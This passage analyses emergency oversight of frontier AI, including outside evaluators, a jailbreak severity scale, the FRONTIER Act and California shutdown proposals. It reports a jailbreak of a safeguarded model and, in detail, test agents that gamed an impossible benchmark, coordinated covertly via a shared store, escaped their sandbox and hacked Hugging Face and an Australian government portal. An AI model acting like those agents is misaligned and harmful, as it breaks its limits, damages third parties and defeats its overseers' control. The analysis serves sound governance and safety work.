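In December 2025, OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, which it described as an advisory group that would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025). Its Frontier Governance Framework says that the company "may" ask outside experts whether its safeguards are sufficient, so it can choose whether to ask, and whom. Both arrangements belong near the bottom of the ladder because they give outsiders the power only to advise.

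### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. In it he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

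A lack of knowledge hampered METR and Redwood Research during their six days at OpenAI. An evaluator who had worked there for months might be less hampered, because they would already know which logs to ask for and which engineers to call.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Depending on the task, the organisations can see source code, training data and monitoring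 systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

These agreements are narrower than what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them and thinks the four organisations were good choices, but argues that the agreements do not provide employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it plans more embedded engagements in the longer term.

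Apollo's terms also show how much an evaluator can say. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These are fairly strong protections for a report that takes months to write. But in an incident, formal confirmation could easily come after the decision has been made.

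The evaluators can discover problems and eventually tell the public, but ITPro's account of the agreements mentions no power to delay or restrict a model. OpenAI also chose the evaluators. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, asks how companies will select their evaluators and argues that companies should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

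### Plans for an industry-wide body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could start work by early 2027. ETV Bharat, citing The Information, reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies are still considering whether it should also test models itself. They want it to be independent of government control, and have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

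The plan resembles the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, except that Hassabis wanted the US government to back his. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The AI companies would fund the body, which would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. If the voluntary tests proved reliable, developers would later have to pass them before offering a model in the United States, according to TechCentral.

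Either body would do most of its work before release. TechCentral suggests that under Hassabis's scheme, developers would fix flaws that appeared after release through a managed patching process, rather than under a sudden government order. This part of the scheme is the most relevant to an emergency and the least developed. Somebody would have to decide how long a model could stay online while its developer prepared the patch. Until the tests became compulsory, the body could only advise.

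TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed out that international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Amodei shares some of this concern and has argued for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Ramos adds that American competition law might prevent rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

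The developers don't all want a common overseer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceXAI, has supported both Amodei's call to slow down and Hassabis's proposal. Meta and SpaceXAI joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in promising the White House that they would "self-police", as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* puts it. OpenAI says this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessment could find that a company's emergency plan is poor, but it would not involve an outsider when the company has to use the plan.

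### Warnings from governments

A government agency may also be the first to find that a model is dangerous and warn its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a British parliamentary committee assurances about such warnings in October 2026. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would check a warning immediately and treat it as a top priority, according to TVN24.

These assurances give the British agencies no more than the power to advise, because the companies would still judge the evidence themselves. The companies would presumably find that advice hard to ignore, but an agency might be unable to share its best evidence because it came from secret sources.

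In an October letter to California's governor, OpenAI backed a firmer rule that would legally require "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such controls would help a company stop a model after deciding to do so, but they would not determine who makes that decision.

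An outside body that got its authority from the developer would have no more control than the developer over models hosted by other firms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, but has no authority over an independent cloud provider. Even if a developer followed its advisers' emergency decision at once, other hosts could keep running the model unless their contracts obliged them to take it down when asked.

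## What did two AI emergencies of 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict two models that the company had released three days earlier and that customers were already using. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack arose in internal testing rather than deployment, but it produced an unusually detailed public record of how a frontier developer handles an emergency and what outside experts can do about it.

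### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested the safeguards for thousands of hours.

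Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials, though about frontier models in general rather than Anthropic's in particular, according to *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (Hellard). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Dario Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

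The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It relied on export controls, the rules that limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, and barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans and the organisations that were using Mythos to defend their software.

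### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The letter did not detail the government's concern. The administration said that hostile actors might jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access.

The safeguards were there to prevent misuse of Mythos, which by Anthropic's own account can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official who heard about a partial bypass three days after the launch could not know how soon a wider one would follow. The government could restore access later if it was wrong, but it could not undo an attack on a bank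 or a power grid.

Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models. Several less capable ones, including competitors' models, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if such a minor finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard resists every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

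The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best argument. If it is right, withdrawing Fable took nothing away from an attacker who knew Amazon's technique and could have used a weaker model instead. But the comparison does not rule out that a better technique might unlock much more. Anthropic also ran these tests itself, and it had a lot to lose because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of what is known about the government's technical case comes from Anthropic's description, so it is hard to judge whether the order was a false alarm.

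### How the models came back

The letter did not describe the problem, so Anthropic could not tell what would end the suspension. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

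The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think this of the original safeguards, the case for a recall was weaker, but this account of their view comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI. CAISI was also not a neutral third party, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

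On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. This worked like an approved customer list, which is one of the milder deployment corrections. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks.

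The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users therefore still faced some disruption after the emergency had ended, all to prevent something that Anthropic regarded as routine defensive work.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Security teams already use a standard score for ordinary software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic began drafting a similar one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version soon after Fable's return. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

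The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

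If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Otherwise the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. This makes it harder for a company to downplay a serious finding.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

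If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero too. But the government might not have accepted that score, and the draft does not specify who should decide when a developer and a government disagree. The scale also measures jailbreaks that somebody has already found, and officials may have been more worried about ones not yet found.

A charter could set a level on this scale at which an emergency advisory body must convene. Anthropic has already promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the scale's most severe level.

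### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could hack. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use in a more restricted form.

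Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. Some concluded that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the test.

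OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents, according to the chronology in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared software store, and by 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

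On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The store crashed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

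By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI's next alert, on Sunday 19 July, concerned agents that had broken into the company's own research infrastructure. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

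OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened, and told the public within two. The more serious failure was in the eight weeks before that, when different teams each saw part of the problem and nobody with the authority to stop the tests combined what they had seen.

OpenAI called in outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new restrictions and their effects, but it did not say that the committee had made any of the decisions to contain the agents. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices.

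### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. In the summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it says only that they "could have".

In the technical report, OpenAI promises to add a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents, and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify the companies affected and approve a restart. OpenAI still had to clarify these powers, which suggests that they were unclear in June and July. The technical report does not name the people who will hold these powers or give anyone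 outside the company a share in them.

OpenAI was more precise about the initial response. Its automated monitors now read the models' recorded reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page the responders at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

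Under this rule, staff must stop a run unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the people investigating the alert could let the run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Pausing a test causes fairly little disruption because a test has no customers, so the rule might be much harder to apply to a model that hospitals are using.

However, the rule might not have been enough on 27 June. The responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing, so this was not a false positive, but they misjudged how much it mattered. The promised list of behaviours that require escalation would help if staff apply it to behaviour they have not seen before.

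OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well with other kinds.

### The outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of METR and Redwood Research's investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the attack and the days before it, and that roughly 700 had taken part in the attack.

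The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack. By then OpenAI had made the main containment decisions. The agreement covered seven questions about the models' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

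The investigators did not examine the warning signs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, how well the company's safeguards worked, how it had handled the investigation and planned its repairs, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The outside report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

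Their access improved over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

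The extra data mattered. Greenblatt said that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). That visit ended on 16 August, almost four weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. An advisory body that had to make a recommendation in the first week would have had only the smaller selection of data, or less.

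OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they stated that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

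Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's findings.

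### A late warning to Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and discovered that another agent had broken into an Australian government website. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got past the restrictions on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal held only aggregated data.

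The breach did little harm, but OpenAI was very slow to warn Australia. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The company told Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security problems. Between those dates, it had published its report on the Hugging Face attack.

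Australian agencies were slow as well. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June.

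OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. An early warning may be wrong, but the owner of a website can begin its own checks with incomplete information, and here the flaw may have stayed open while OpenAI checked. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his conclusion that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

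### What a standing body could have changed

In the Fable case, an outside authority had the power to act but no agreed procedure for using it. OpenAI had outside experts, but they had no power over its response. An emergency advisory body could have helped in both cases, though not at every stage.

With Fable, the best time to consult an advisory body would have been before the order, when Amazon had reported its finding and officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's account mentions no independent review at that point. The most useful question was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and Anthropic had a preliminary answer by the evening of 12 June. Experts who already had access to the models could probably have checked that answer within a day. They might also have proposed a narrower fix, such as having an older model handle all requests to find vulnerabilities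 until Anthropic had trained a better classifier.

The advisory body could not have overruled the Commerce Department, so Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. Its members would have needed security clearances to assess secret evidence. It might also have agreed with the government. The facts about Amazon's technique were fairly easy to establish, but how much risk to accept from the next technique was a matter of judgement on which independent experts could reasonably have differed.

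The body could have done more to shorten the suspension. With a charter in place, the government and Anthropic could have agreed on the first day which tests the model had to pass before it returned, and who would run them. Instead, they had to work this out while customers waited.

At OpenAI, the body could have been involved only if its charter covered loss of control during testing, as the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident does. A charter limited to deployment incidents would have excluded the whole affair. Even with the broader charter, the body could have done nothing between 11 and 13 July, because OpenAI did not know about the attack and so would not have called it.

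The decision to resume testing on 7 July offered a much better opportunity. OpenAI had just found that its agents had taken control of an important system, and the tests were already suspended. If the charter had required independent approval before a restart, the reviewers could have asked for every earlier alert involving the same system, and this might have turned up the findings of 27 June, which the leaders did not have. The reviewers might also have missed the danger, since they would have depended on the same staff for information. But asking them would have delayed only a test, and the attack began four days later.

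Timing would have been a problem for an advisory body in both cases. The order reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. The body would also have needed a way to hear from other companies, because Amazon found the jailbreak and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

The delay in telling Australia would have been the easiest failure to prevent, because preventing it required little technical judgement. A charter could have required OpenAI to tell the body about any break-in within a day of documenting it, and allowed the body to warn the victim if the company had not done so by a fixed deadline. The body would have needed a direct contact in the Australian government, since an email to the public inbox would have waited there just as long.

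## What emergency powers do laws give governments, expert panels and licensed verifiers?

The US government used export controls to make Anthropic restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. In early December, Congress still had not passed a law designed for emergencies involving AI models. The most detailed attempt is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. California's government has recommended a shutdown power of its own. The European Union already has powers to restrict a model, and an official panel of experts can prompt the European Commission to use them.

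### What is law and what is only proposed

A developer that breaks California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, faces a fine of $1 million per violation, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). The state can punish a company for failing to report an incident, but it cannot immediately shut down a model.

In September 2026 the governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a certification system for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An analysis of SB 813 by the California State Assembly describes a new state commission that would publish standards for assessing models and decide which auditors qualify as IVOs. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), IVOs under SB 813 review models for safety risks and make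 recommendations.

Stronger powers in California have only been recommended. The same executive order commissioned a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which the state's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom's administration then drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Lawmakers are unlikely to do so, because the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that he expected lawmakers to take up AI in January.

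Newsom plans an order that would let state agencies prepare for laws that do not yet exist, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, but a law that California passes in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes two faster routes. Lawmakers could pass an urgency measure, which takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Becerra could also call a special session, whose laws take effect about three months after it ends.

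Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved by giving help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful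 human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

An order could apply to all uses of a model or only to some users, purposes or means of access, and it could depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore order many of the milder deployment corrections as well as a shutdown. The power would also cover development and internal use, so it could apply to tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

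The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, not a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. In that case, the developer must promptly get a chance to fix the problem after the order arrives.

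Every order must identify the model, describe the dangerous activity with reasonable precision and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order must describe the change. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another one based only on the same facts.

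To extend the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional order expires. The final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing the relevant risk, the Secretary must also apply them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, but each one requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

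Throughout this process, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill's panels of outside experts advise only on licensing IVOs, and no outsider has to see the evidence before the Secretary restricts a model.

### Hearings, courts and the end of an order

A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. These rights are useful, but an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final determination.

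Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The subsection on judicial review makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore challenge the constitutionality of the power immediately, but would have to wait for a final order to argue in court that the Secretary had misread the test results.

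If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and never issued a final one, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. This is a serious weakness, because 45 days without its main product could badly damage a company. The sponsors were presumably worried that a judge with little time and no technical help might put a dangerous model back online. A compromise would be to let a court hear an urgent challenge after the first week or two, while the restrictions stayed in place.

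After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The restrictions continue during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The court can overturn the order if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Courts applying that standard give considerable weight to the Secretary's judgement, so showing that other experts disagreed would usually not be enough.

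The bill is clearer than most emergency rules about lifting orders. The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or partly, once its stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, and a report every six months on how the power was used. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so for the first six weeks the public might know only what the developer chose to disclose.

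Penalties for disobeying an order run up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly acts with the developer to evade it, and would cover modified versions of the model by default. These provisions might help with copies that other companies host, though a host acting independently could argue that the order did not apply to it.

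### The IVO's duty to refer

The bill gives IVOs a role in emergencies that they do not have under current California law. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. The IVO would be entitled to see the company's systems and unredacted records and to talk to its staff.

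If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order. The IVO would have no discretion to hold back the referral and give its client another month. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive copies of referrals, so the Secretary would not be the only official who knew about the warning.

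But the referral itself does not restrict the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary decides whether to act on it, has no deadline for responding, and does not have to explain a decision to do nothing. The IVO's 72-hour deadline runs from its determination, not from the incident, so an IVO that spent two weeks examining the evidence before reaching a conclusion would still be on time.

The bill gives IVOs some reason to report problems. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately safe, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It is also immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assesses. These rules should make an IVO worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. That is probably the better incentive for an organisation that cannot itself shut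 anything down, although a Secretary who received many weak referrals might start to ignore them.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this division of labour because specialists do the continuous assessment and the Commerce Department intervenes only when a catastrophe is imminent. The arrangement depends on the two cooperating in an emergency, but the bill has few provisions for this. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident, but the Secretary does not have to consult the IVO before restricting a model that the IVO knows well.

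### Fable 5 under the bill

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, the same department would have been in charge, but it would have needed a different legal basis. Federal officials, including the President, could have restricted a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. An export-control order issued for that reason would have been unenforceable, and Anthropic could have asked a court to block it immediately.

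The government might have avoided this rule by citing Chinese access to American technology as its concern, rather than an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would then have had to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive. The letter Anthropic received did not explain the concern in detail, so it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

Under section 8, the Secretary would have had to connect Amazon's jailbreak to a possible incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A few known vulnerabilities and one demonstrated exploit seem to fall well short of that threshold. The Secretary could have relied instead on the likelihood that somebody would soon find a wider jailbreak, but would have had to write that reasoning down.

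Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing, and the bill is ambiguous about whether this would count. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with cyber weapons only if the help is not publicly available, which favours Anthropic. The definition also excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Officials could argue that sharing a flaw with competitors' models does not make a company's model safe.

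Officials would also have had to give Anthropic formal notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. They had already asked the company to withdraw Fable, reportedly without success, so another warning probably would not have changed the decision. They might also have skipped the notice by declaring the risk too imminent to wait.

The greatest difference would have come after the order, when the government would have had to describe the problem and state what would end the suspension. Anthropic spent much of the next two weeks working these out while it built a new classifier, and it might have finished sooner with clear conditions. The order could also have been narrower, for example by requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique or by exempting the organisations that were using Mythos to defend their software.

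Other protections would have made little difference to the suspension, which lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first Monday, the Secretary could have waited until 15 July to decide. The bill ends a provisional order no later than seven days after the decision, so the order could have lasted until 22 July. No court would have reviewed the technical evidence in that time. Congress would have received the order by 15 June, and its committees could have asked questions but could not have lifted it. The bill would not have required the independent check most needed in Fable's case, a quick comparison with other models by people who worked for neither Anthropic nor the government.

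### California's proposed shutdown power

California's report recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

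The developer would have the first chance to contain the danger, and the state would step in only if the company refused or was unable to. This limit is sensible because a company already shutting down its model needs time and perhaps technical help, and a government order would add little.

The proposal would also require developers to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers for ending training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access. Independent evaluators would test the plans, including against a model that resisted shutdown or copied itself to other servers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* notes that models already running on servers outside the developer's control would remain difficult to disable.

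Developers would have better access to the courts than under the federal bill. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction without waiting for a final order. California would also require officials to choose the mildest effective measure, whereas the FRONTIER Act merely permits this. But "compelling evidence" is a demanding standard. In the first hours of an incident, the state might have good reason to worry without having compelling evidence, particularly if the developer held most of the data.

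The report contains only recommendations, and legislators would still have to settle many details that the federal bill already covers, such as how long an order could last. They would also have to decide who in the state government could sign one.

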